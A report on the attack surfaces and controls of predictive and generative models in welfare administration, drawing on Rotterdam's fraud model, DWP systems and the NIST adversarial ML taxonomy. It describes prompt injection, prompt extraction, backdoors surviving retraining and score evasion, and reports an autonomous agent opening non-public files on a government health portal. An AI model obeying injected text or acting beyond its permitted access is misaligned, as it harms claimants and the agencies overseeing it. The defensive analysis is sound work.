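# Securing machine-learning systems in government decision-making: attack surfaces and controls for predictive and generative models

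## Predictive and generative systems in public administration

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Benefits agencies, tax offices and public health insurers use two main kinds of machine-learning system. Predictive models turn a record, such as a benefit claim, into a score, class or rank, which officials use to decide which cases to examine more closely. Generative systems produce text or other content from a written request and any documents supplied with it, and officials use them to summarise files or draft letters. Both kinds can influence who gets money and both handle personal data, so they attract people who want to manipulate them or obtain the data. Their protections differ because predictive outputs and generated text go wrong in different ways.

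### How a predictive model works

Training starts from a table of past cases. Each row is a record of one case, such as a single claimant. Each column is a feature, an input field such as declared income or number of children. An extra column holds the label, the outcome officials recorded when they closed the case, such as "fraud found" or "no fraud found". A learning algorithm searches the table for combinations of feature values that tend to go with "fraud found". The result is a model, stored as a file, that takes a new, unlabelled record and returns a risk score, usually between 0 and 1. The agency sets a threshold, and cases that score above it go to an investigator. Developers normally hold back some past cases from training to compare the model's scores with known outcomes.

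Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows all of these parts in a real system. The city pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and from 2017 to 2021 it used the model to help choose which of them to investigate. Most of the detail comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the source code and model file through freedom-of-information requests, and the city accidentally released the training records to it.

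The model took 315 features, including age, gender, neighbourhood and days at the current address. Dozens more counted appointments and messages between the recipient and the city. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the 315 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, for instance of a person's ability to convince others. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the model received only a 1 for any comment and a 0 for an empty field, so praise and complaint had the same effect on the score.

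The city took its labels from its own earlier investigations. The training data covered 12,707 people it had investigated, about half of whom were labelled as fraud cases. Among recipients the city had picked at random, only about 21% had broken a rule. The training data combined random picks with cases from anonymous tips and themed checks on particular groups, which probably explains much of the gap. The fraud label also covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes on a form. A model trained on this data learns to predict what past investigations found, often in people someone already had reason to suspect, which is only a rough proxy for who commits fraud.

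The learning algorithm was a gradient boosting machine, which builds its score from many small decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. The web project *rotterdam risk scores* reproduces one tree from the model. Its path includes tests such as whether a person had a child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for fewer than 4,550 days and has fewer than 4.5 appointment write-ups with distinct results. The path ends at the value 0.0066.

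That value means almost nothing on its own. The first tree gives a rough estimate, the algorithm measures the errors on the training cases, and it then fits the next tree to those errors. It repeats this until it has 500 trees of up to nine tests each. The model adds up the 500 values and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. In the usual version of the method, a sum *s* becomes 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a sum of 1 gives about 0.73. No feature has a fixed weight in such a model, so being male can raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on which tests come before and after the test on gender.

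Rotterdam ranked everyone by score and treated the top 10% as high risk, rather than using a fixed score as its threshold. It typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, skipping some it had checked recently. Ranking matters for security because when one person's score drops, somebody else moves up the list.

An income consultant then carried out each investigation and decided whether the benefit was lawful, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's public description of the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment for a planned successor, states that this official does not know how the person was selected. The score therefore determined only who was invited, but an invitation could still have serious consequences. Investigations ranged from a review of bank statements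 to home visits, and Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that hundreds of people with high scores lost their benefits.

Despite its complexity, the model was only a small improvement on random selection. According to internal documents, it was 50% more accurate. If that figure compares hit rates, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 picked at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing".

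The city suspended it in 2021 (the register entry gives February 2022 as the end date). It later abandoned the successor, which was to learn only from randomly selected cases, because it could not rule out bias. The city denies in the same register entry that the algorithm processed age, but age was by far the most important feature in the city's own evaluation. Anyone securing a system like this should take the list of features from the model file rather than from a public description.

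Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of the same general type. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. As DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains, high-risk requests go to staff mixed with a random control group, and staff see neither the score nor the fact that a model picked the case. The department puts the model at about three times as effective as the random sample. Direct savings are modest all the same, under £5 million in three years from about 7,000 rejected requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

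The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had one deployed machine-learning model in October 2025 and four others in development or testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial of a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. The US Medicare agency, by comparison, uses more than 300 models to monitor healthcare providers, according to an official at a webinar covered by MeriTalk.

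### How a generative system works

A typical generative system has at its core a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. A user sends it a prompt, for example a request to summarise a claimant's appeal in ten lines. Before the model runs, the system usually adds standing instructions from the agency and passages that a search component has retrieved from case files, policy manuals or the claimant's letters.

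The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with no firm barrier between the agency's instructions and a stranger's letter. This makes prompt injection possible, where the system treats text as an instruction although it should only be data. A predictive model has no equivalent weakness. In an income field, for example, the worst a claimant can do is enter a false income.

A generative model writes free text one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, whereas a finished predictive model like Rotterdam's always gives the same record the same score. Some generative systems can also call software functions, known as tools, to look up a record, fill in a form or send a message, so an error in the text can lead to a wrong action.

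MeriTalk reported that staff at the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services use AI tools to organise data and prepare documents for human review. Document preparation is a typical use of generative systems, but MeriTalk did not specify what kind of model the agency uses for it. The Internal Revenue Service has piloted AI agents, which are generative systems that can use tools.

A single process can also use both predictive and generative systems. One of the features in Rotterdam's risk model was the number of words a social worker had written about a person. If an agency with a similar model let a generative system draft the social workers' notes, its risk scores would shift even though the risk model had not changed, and anyone who could influence the drafts could influence the scores.

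### An example agency

Few real agencies publish enough figures to work a case through from start to finish, so the arithmetic here belongs to an invented one. The example agency receives 100,000 claims a year, each worth $3,000, and 2,000 of them are fraudulent. Its model scores every claim and flags the 5,000 with the highest scores. Investigators find fraud in 1,000 of those. A further 1,000 claims get a random check, an investigation of a case chosen by chance, whatever its score. Leaving the random checks aside, the year looks like this:

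| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 1,000 of 5,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, here 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. The model leads investigators to $3 million of fraud and misses another $3 million. The other 4,000 flagged claims belong to honest people, who face an investigation and perhaps a late payment. If the agency lowered the threshold, it would catch more fraud but would almost certainly investigate a larger share of honest claimants too.

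By real standards this is a very good model. Since 2% of claims are fraudulent, 5,000 claims picked by chance would contain about 100 frauds, and the model finds ten times that. DWP reports a factor of about three, and Rotterdam's was about one and a half. (The factors are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how common fraud is and on how many cases an agency flags.)

A real agency would not know that there were 2,000 frauds and would have to estimate the total from random checks. In a random sample of 1,000 claims, it should expect to find about 20 frauds, half of which the model missed. The count would usually vary by chance between 12 and 29, so the estimate of total fraud could range from 1,200 to 2,900. This estimate is rough, but without random checks the agency could measure only the model's precision and would have to guess at its recall, and fraudsters who had learned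 to stay below the threshold might never appear in the agency's statistics.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims, all of which apply to benefits work. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn certain information, such as a claimant's medical history or debts. Agencies also extend it to the workings of their models. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, Denmark's benefits agency refused Amnesty International full access to its fraud-detection code and data, partly on the ground that the details would help fraudsters exploit the system. DWP likewise withholds the architecture of its advances model and the description of its training data.

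Integrity means that data, models and results stay correct, and that only authorised people can change them. An employee who lowers a relative's risk score violates integrity. An outsider who gets a false "no fraud" label into the training table also violates it, though the damage appears only when the agency next trains its model.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. DWP's advances model scores requests in real time, before payment, and applicants need the money for bills before their first benefit arrives. If the model went down, the department would have to either pay requests without this check or delay payments to people who can't easily wait.

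### Attack, error and bias

An attack is a deliberate act, against the wishes of the agency that runs a system, to make that system give a result, reveal information or stop working. An error is a wrong input or output that nobody intended. Bias here means error that affects one group more often or more severely than another.

British benefit statistics also separate fraud from error by intent. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) classes an overpayment as fraud when the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and is suspected of fraudulent intent, and as claimant error when DWP believes there was no such intent. Official error covers mistakes and delays by the authorities. The estimates for 2025–26 are £6.8 billion for fraud, £2.0 billion for claimant error and £1.1 billion for official error.

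A claimant can leave a wage undeclared through fraud or by honest mistake. The model receives the same false number either way, so a control that compares it with an independent record works against both. The National Audit Office makes a similar point about claimants who misreport income from other benefits. DWP already holds that information, and the auditors think that using it better could cut these overpayments significantly. They also object to DWP recording some of these cases as claimant error, so public bodies can disagree about who made the mistake even when the facts are known.

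Some benefit fraud is also an attack on the model. Someone who hides a wage to stay under an income limit deceives the agency without attacking the model. If the same person chooses the figure they report to keep their risk score low, they also attack the model, a technique called evasion.

A model can be biased without being attacked. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model referred different groups with how often staff then confirmed fraud. The model referred more requests from several age groups than from claimants aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed fraud in a smaller share of those referrals. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. DWP judged the concern about unfair treatment minimal, but decided to retrain the model.

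The same defect can nevertheless be both a bias and a security problem, and each problem can affect the other. DWP notes that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may share characteristics with honest requests from a particular group. If members of a criminal ring pose as young single tenants in hundreds of claims, a model trained on the results will learn to associate that group with fraud, and honest claimants in the group will face extra investigations.

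Conversely, an accidental bias can give an attacker an opening. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics and skew the welfare model's results. Rotterdam's training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. This was unfair to young recipients, whom the model scored on very little evidence. It also left the model vulnerable, because someone able to alter a few dozen labels might have changed how it treated every young person in the city. Wherever a model scores a group too low, a fraudster also has a reason to pose as a member of that group.

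Adding more randomly selected cases to the training table would help with both the unfairness and the fragility. Intent matters again after this repair, because an accidental skew should then stay small until the claimants or the rules change, but a person who was exploiting the skew will start trying to manipulate other fields.

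## Mapping inputs, outputs and attackers

Which fields someone can manipulate depends on who fills them in and who can edit them later. An agency should therefore map the whole route from application to decision before it chooses any protection. The work has five steps:

1. Draw the path of a claim from application to decision, with every database, data feed and person along it.
2. List every input to the model and everyone who can change it.
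3. List every output and everyone who sees it or could guess it.
4. Name the likely attackers and note what access each already has.
5. Rank the risks by the damage an attack could do, how easy it is and how long it would go unnoticed.

At the example agency, a claim starts with an online form. Overnight, software adds the claimant's savings from a bank feed and their address from the population register. A caseworker reads the file and rates how consistent the answers are. The model scores the claim, and if the score is among the 5,000 highest, an investigator examines it and records "fraud found" or "no fraud found". A payments clerk then releases or withholds the $3,000. Once a year, developers add the investigators' results to the training table and train a new model, so those results affect how later claims are scored.

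### Who controls the inputs

The attacks to expect depend on a model's output as well as its input. Applicants control whatever they declare, and free text gives them more room for manipulation than a numeric field, even when the model is predictive. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that uses the words in a claimant's message to estimate whether the message may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent ones first. The model takes free text, as a generative assistant does, but its output is a prediction, so a claimant can't give it instructions. They could still choose words that move their message up the queue.

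Employers report wages, and banks report balances. Applicants can't edit these records directly, but they can influence them, for instance by moving money to a relative's account before the bank reports the balance. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and doesn't report it, the official figure will be too low, and comparing it with the applicant's form won't reveal the problem if the applicant gives the same false number.

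Caseworkers control notes and ratings. In Rotterdam, one caseworker recorded that a woman's clothing, makeup or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application. Such observations influenced the fraud score, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A caseworker in that position can change a score without access to the model.

Other agencies supply records that the receiving agency doesn't maintain. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a service that alerts municipalities when someone receives social assistance from more than one of them, for example after moving house, so that they can stop the unlawful payments. A false match in such a feed could lead a municipality to stop someone's benefit even if no model had scored that person.

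The model's past results are also an input. The example agency investigates about 6,000 claims a year, and the model selects 5,000 of them, so about five in six new labels come from those claims. A type of fraud that the model never flags can enter the training table only through the random checks.

For many fields, more than one person or system can set the value. A claimant may enter an address on a form, a caseworker may correct it, and the population register may then overwrite it. The map should name all three, because whichever writes last determines the value the model receives.

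### Who sees the outputs

A risk score reveals more than a flag does. If a small change to a claim lowers its score from 0.71 to 0.68, anyone who can see the score knows that the change helped, even if the claim is still above the threshold. Someone who sees only the flag can't tell whether a change helped until the claim falls below the threshold.

A claim's rank depends on the other claims submitted, so attackers can also push fraudulent claims off the investigation list by adding decoys. Suppose a fraud group sends the example agency 500 decoy claims designed to score high. The agency still investigates 5,000 claims, so 500 others drop off the list. At the usual precision of 20%, up to about 100 of those would be fraudulent, though the real number would probably be lower because the displaced claims are the lowest-scoring ones on the list.

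Some systems also give reasons for their outputs. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city piloted in 2023, labelled some benefit applications as worth investigating and displayed the data that led to the label, according to the Dutch government's register. Caseworkers need these reasons to judge whether a flag makes sense, but anyone who collects enough of them can work out which fields matter most.

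Claimants always learn when a payment stops, and they may notice a delay. They can treat either as a rough sign that the model flagged them. Random checks make this sign less reliable, but only slightly in the example agency, where about one investigation in six is random.

Free text is the hardest output to list because it can contain anything in the documents supplied to the system. A summary for one official may include a relative's medical history, and the official may read only the summary and not the rest of the file.

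The list should also cover material about the model. Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse Reports its training data, but sent a web file with charts of each variable. The code behind the charts accidentally included real training records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Apparently, nobody at the city had considered that charts could expose individual records.

Outsiders can also obtain a copy of the scoring method. Over two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a fraud scorecard that consisted of a spreadsheet with a small program attached. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how journalists obtained the scorecard, rebuilt its calculations and made an interactive version in which users can enter data. This served public scrutiny, but any municipality still using the scorecard would have to assume that claimants could test their answers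 before applying.

### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens.

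Three of the attacker's goals are to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, which match the classic concerns of information security. "Privacy" here also covers secrets about the model, which security staff would normally classify under confidentiality. Attackers of generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system may produce. For example, a person who gets an agency's chatbot to write a fake letter from an employer is misusing it, even if no agency data changes or leaks.

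Access means the parts of a system an attacker can reach. In predictive models, these may be the training data, the labels, the model file, the source code or the inputs to the finished model. Some attackers can only send queries and observe the answers. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the system will later take in. Any benefits claimant can gain this control by sending a letter that the system will process.

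Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the model and its training data, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and learn from the model's outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the list of features. Recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In a benefits agency, each query to the live model is a claim in somebody's name, so a lone applicant gets perhaps one try a year. An employee with access to a test copy could run 1,000 queries in an afternoon.

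In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a dataset, a software library or a ready-made model before the agency receives it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden malicious behaviour in a language model survived further training, so an agency can't rely on adapting a purchased model to local work to remove such behaviour.

The main classes divide between the two kinds of system as follows:

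| Attack class | What the attacker does | Predictive | Generative | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes the input to a finished model to get a chosen result | Yes | No | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Reconstructs a model, or a usable copy, from its answers | Yes | Yes, though missing from the index | Privacy |
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data, labels or the model | Yes | Yes | Mainly availability and integrity |
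| Membership inference | Works out whether a person's record was in the training data | Yes | Yes | Privacy |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model or component before delivery | Yes | Yes | Depends on the tampering |
| Prompt injection | Gets the system to treat text as an instruction | No | Yes | All four |
| Prompt extraction | Obtains the agency's standing instructions | No | Yes | Privacy |
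| Compromise of connected resources | Uses the system to reach linked mail, files or databases | No | Yes | Privacy |
| Misuse | Gets around the owner's limits on output | No | Yes | Misuse |

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues applies model extraction to both predictive and generative models, and describes an experiment that recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models through queries. Its index, however, lists the attack only under predictive models, so a reader who relies on the index would wrongly conclude that generative models are immune. In June 2025, NIST announced an error on the page containing the predictive half of the index and referred readers to the potential updates for a future revision.

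The division also depends more on the task than on the technology. An agency that uses a large language model to sort messages into urgent and routine is using a generative model for a predictive task. Claimants can then try to choose words that change the result, as in evasion, or insert instructions into their messages, so the agency should check both sets of rows.

### The attackers

Individual applicants are the most numerous attackers and have the least access. Each knows their own circumstances, controls a few fields and sees little beyond whether the money arrives. A successful lie is worth $3,000 to one applicant in the example agency, but applicants can learn from each other, and a description of the lie on a popular forum could reach hundreds of claimants.

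Organised groups can use many identities and compare the results. The best-documented case in the NIST taxonomy involves face recognition, which several US states used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool these checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The count doesn't distinguish groups from lone claimants or show how many attempts succeeded. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

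Wigs are much simpler than the mathematical attacks common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues report a study that also found simple methods. Among 4,600 web pages for which a commercial detector of fraudulent sites gave uncertain results, researchers identified 100 deliberate attempts at evasion, which relied on tricks such as cropping or blurring images. An agency should probably test for simple manipulation first, although very subtle attacks are less likely to appear in a study.

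Staff can misuse access they already have. A caseworker can edit notes, an investigator records the results that later become labels, and an administrator may be able to change the threshold. Some act for money or to help a relative, and others may want to close cases faster.

Suppliers can know more about a model than the agency that uses it. Rotterdam built its model with help from the consultancy Accenture. A supplier in that role may have the source code, the training data and access to later updates, so an intruder in the supplier's network would start with white-box knowledge.

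States may want the records behind a $3,000 benefit, such as the current address of a refugee who fled their territory, or they may want to disrupt payments during a crisis. They have little reason to steal the benefit itself. A state that seeks addresses will probably target the database or a staff account and may have no interest in the model.

Since 2026 the list of attackers has to include autonomous AI agents. In June of that year, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent breached a portal, not a model. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). An attack is usually defined as a deliberate act, and the agent's owner may have meant no harm,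 but the map should still include such agents because the files are exposed either way.

### Four uses compared

The likely attacker depends on what the system is used for. Eligibility scoring estimates whether an applicant meets the conditions for a benefit or service. Risk scoring of people predicts someone's future conduct. For example, COMPAS, developed by the US company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rotterdam's model was partly fraud detection and partly risk scoring of people, because it scored every recipient whether or not they had done anything suspicious.

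| Use | Input type | Output type | Likely attacker | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Claim fields, bank and employer data, past results | Score, rank or flag | Organised fraud group | The agency pays many false claims and investigates honest people instead |
| Eligibility scoring | Declared income, household and savings | Score or class, often with a reason | Single applicant | Eligible people go without money they need |
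| Risk scoring of people | Personal history, officials' assessments, other agencies' records | Score or class | Staff member with access to the record | Someone loses their liberty or income because of an altered record |
| Generative assistant | Letters, case files, policy manuals, prompts | Free text, sometimes an action through a tool | Anyone whose document enters the file | Private records leave the agency, or an official relies on a false summary |

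The attacker column lists the attacker to consider first, but others may matter more in a particular agency. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, which supports a project on security controls, also separates predictive from generative systems and adds categories for single agents and groups of agents. An assistant that can send messages or change records counts as an agent, even if its supplier calls it something else.

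### Six fields in the example agency

DWP has piloted models for detecting fraud and error related to people living together, self-employment, capital and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Four of the six fields below are based on those subjects, and the other two are a caseworker's rating and the result of the claimant's last investigation.

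Each loss is a rough estimate for one attack. The estimates assume that the model normally flags half of the fraudulent claims involved, as it does across the whole agency, and that a successful attack lets that half through as well.

| Field | Who supplies it | Who else can change it | Attack to consider | Extra loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | Applicant | Caseworker | A group files 200 false claims for people who supposedly live alone | $300,000 |
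| Self-employed earnings | Applicant | Caseworker | One applicant understates them | $1,500 on average |
| Savings | Bank | Staff who run the feed; applicant, by moving money | Someone corrupts the feed, and recall falls from 50% to 30% | $1.2 million |
| Registered address | Population register | Register staff; applicant, by registering falsely | A register official adds 50 false addresses for false claims | $75,000 |
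| Caseworker's rating | Caseworker | Supervisor | A caseworker improves the ratings of all 500 claims they handle | $15,000 |
| Last investigation result | Investigator | Database administrator | An investigator clears every fraud among their 300 cases | $150,000 |

The savings figure follows from the agency's 2,000 frauds. If recall is 30% instead of 50%, the model misses another 400 of them, which at $3,000 each comes to $1.2 million. The caseworker's 500 claims would include about 10 frauds, of which the model would normally flag 5. If 20 investigators share the 6,000 investigations equally, each handles about 50 of the 1,000 frauds the model finds.

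Self-employed earnings should not rank last, even though these figures alone would put them there. Understating earnings takes no skill or inside access, and many applicants can do it independently. If 500 fraudulent applicants did so, the extra loss would be $750,000.

That moves earnings to the top of the list, just ahead of the savings feed. A single attack on the savings feed could cost more, but far fewer people could carry one out. The group of 200 false claims comes third, since ID.me's experience suggests that people do attempt identity fraud on a large scale.

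The investigation result deserves more attention than its $150,000 alone would justify. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. An investigator's job already gives them some of that control. An investigator who cleared 50 frauds would also put 50 false labels into the next training table, equal to about 5% of the frauds the model found that year.

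Money is also a poor measure of the harm done by manipulating the caseworker's rating. A caseworker who worsens an honest claimant's rating costs the agency almost nothing, but may expose the claimant to an investigation. In Rotterdam, small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands for people the model had flagged. An agency that wants to protect claimants as well as its budget should rank the rating above the registered address. The NIST taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use, so the agency's leadership must decide and record the decision.

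### When the map stops at the model

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to traditional cybersecurity, but they advise organisations to consider the full attack surface, including data supply chains, software, networks and storage. A team that used only the index as a checklist would miss that advice and find no entry for dishonest clerks.

Suppose the example agency makes this mistake. It locks the model file, limits queries and tests the model with false applications. Then the bank feed fails, and the software enters zero for everyone's savings. The model still runs and the agency still flags the 5,000 highest scores, so the daily workload looks normal. If recall falls to 30%, investigators find 600 frauds a year instead of 1,000, and precision drops from 20% to 12%. The agency sees the drop only as investigators close their cases, which takes weeks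 or months, and may blame a change in the claimants. An attacker who could cause the failure would have that long to exploit it.

Staff can defeat the system at a step even further from the model. If the payments clerk can release money while an investigation is open, the clerk can help ten fraudulent claimants collect $30,000 even though the model correctly flagged all ten. The model's precision and recall would not change.

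## Protecting a risk score against false or adjusted applications

Applicants can attack a risk score through the answers they give. Choosing answers to get a lower score from a finished model is called evasion. It benefits the applicant only if the claim also looks credible and still qualifies for the $3,000.

### The cheapest change that works

Write *x* for the record an attacker would submit if there were no model, and *x′* for the record they submit instead. The attacker's problem is then to

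minimise *c*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) < *t*, *x′* ∈ *V*, and *x′ⱼ* = *xⱼ* for every field *j* that the attacker can't change.

Here *c* measures the money, effort and risk the change takes, *f* is the model and *t* is the threshold. *V* is the set of valid records, meaning those that pass the form's checks and still earn a payment. For a claimant hiding a wage, one false answer may lower the score a little and add nothing to *c*, while another may lower it more but require a relative's help. The attacker wants the combination of answers with the lowest *c* that brings the score below *t*.

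Researchers first studied evasion on images, and the usual definition still comes from that work, according to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies. The attacker may change image *x* into *x′* as long as ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, where the left side measures the total size of the pixel changes and ε is a small limit. The attack succeeds if the model then gives a wrong answer. The limit makes sense for images because pixel values run from, say, 0 to 255, and people don't notice if thousands of them shift by one or two.

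A claim can't be altered freely. Some fields, such as date of birth, can't change at all. Others accept only certain values, and some depend on each other. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. The numerical size of a change is also a poor guide to how much it affects the claim's meaning. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single field but describes a different case, and may well change the correct decision.

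Models built from decision trees, like Rotterdam's, also differ from most image models because their scores move in steps. A test for 4,550 days at the current address gives the same result for 5,000 days as for 10,000, but a difference of one day at the cut-off can change the result. An attacker who can't see the trees has to find these steps by trial and error.

An agency can make *V* smaller at very little cost by adding checks to its form, but each check also excludes some honest people. A rule that rejects every claim in which rent exceeds income would stop careless liars, but also people living on savings or loans from family.

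### Lying, gaming and real change

A claimant can get a lower score in three ways. They can lie, which changes the record but not their circumstances. They can game the model by changing something real that affects the score but not their entitlement to the money. Or their circumstances can change in a way that alters both the record and the correct decision.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as a strategic use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but give an unintended advantage. Its example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books nobody will read.

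Rotterdam's model counted appointments and messages between recipients and the city. If more contact raised the score, a recipient who knew this could have lowered their score without lying, by writing less often. An honest recipient who feared an investigation would have had the same reason to avoid contact, and might have missed out on help they needed. But a recipient who found a job and reported the wage would have changed the facts the city wanted to know.

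False statements, gaming and real changes in circumstances need different responses. An agency can catch a false statement by checking the field against an independent record. That check can't catch gaming, because the record is accurate, so the agency has to change how much the field counts. If an applicant's circumstances have really changed, the score should change too, and the agency has nothing to defend against.

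It can be hard to tell lying from gaming the model. A claimant might move savings to a sister's account the day before the bank reports the balance. This is lying if the money is still theirs to spend. If they have truly given it away, they are gaming the model, unless the benefit rules forbid such gifts.

### Rules that anticipate the response

Hardt and colleagues describe classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f*. Contestant sees the rule and may change their input from *x* to Δ(*x*) at a cost that both players know. Contestant wants to be accepted while keeping that cost low. Jury wants to maximise Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))], the probability that the decision on the changed input matches *h*(*x*), the correct decision on the original one.

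The school example shows why Jury should set a stricter threshold than the one it cares about. Suppose a place is worth $200 to a family, a book costs $10, and the school wants families that own more than 50 books. If it asks for 51, every family with 32 to 50 books will buy the rest, because even 19 books cost only $190. If it asks for 70, a family with 51 books will still buy the 19 it needs, but a family with 50 would have to spend $200 and so would gain nothing. The stricter rule therefore admits the right families, but those with 51 to 69 books, who already deserved a place, have to buy books they don't want.

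A benefits agency can't copy this directly. If it lowered its threshold because fraudsters can lower their scores by a few points, it would also flag honest claimants who score just below the old threshold, most of whom haven't adjusted their applications. The example agency also can't lower its threshold without hiring more investigators, because its current staff can investigate only 5,000 flagged claims.

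The best rule can also be very hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change depends on one number for the starting point and another for the end point, as with books. They prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them. These are worst-case results, and an agency can often avoid the difficulty by making simpler assumptions about costs.

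A method for resisting gaming may work even when its assumptions are rough. Hardt and colleagues tested theirs on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of the revenue spammers would lose by changing their messages. A small amount of gaming was enough for the method to beat a standard classifier, even when the estimate was substantially wrong. But the gaming was simulated, so the test couldn't show how real people would react.

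### Phone use in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Nairobi that tested this. The researchers recruited 1,557 adults who agreed to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated digital lenders, which set credit limits from such data. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid small weekly rewards instead.

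In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, and the app recorded what they normally did. In other weeks, the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent in the evening. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) that the amount was also random and sometimes negative, so that participants lost money for each action. Participants' responses to these incentives showed how hard each behaviour was to change.

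In the model, a person whose natural behaviour is *x* moves to *x* + *C*⁻¹β, where β is the reward per action and *C* measures how quickly the effort grows. By the estimates in the appendix, a reward of one cent per action would lead to about 30 extra texts a week, but only about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to arrange than outgoing ones. In the 2020 analysis, someone at the 90th percentile for ease of manipulation found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

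Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they were, for example, high-income earners. The app scored some participants with a standard rule, fitted to normal behaviour, and others with a robust rule, which minimised the expected error after people changed their behaviour in response. For income, the robust rule gave each text sent almost three quarters less weight than the standard rule did, but gave outgoing calls nearly the same weight. The researchers told some participants the exact formula and others only the goal.

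The standard rule's typical error across all goals was $4.00 with the formula hidden and $4.93 with it disclosed. The robust rule's typical error was $3.80 with the formula hidden and $4.31 with it disclosed. The newer analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) found that disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

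Anticipating manipulation helped, but the predictions were poor to begin with. Normal phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, and the average payout was around $3, less than the typical error. Nobody in Nairobi risked a penalty, and the disclosed rules were linear formulas with three inputs, far simpler than Rotterdam's model. Each version had fewer than 300 person-weeks of data.

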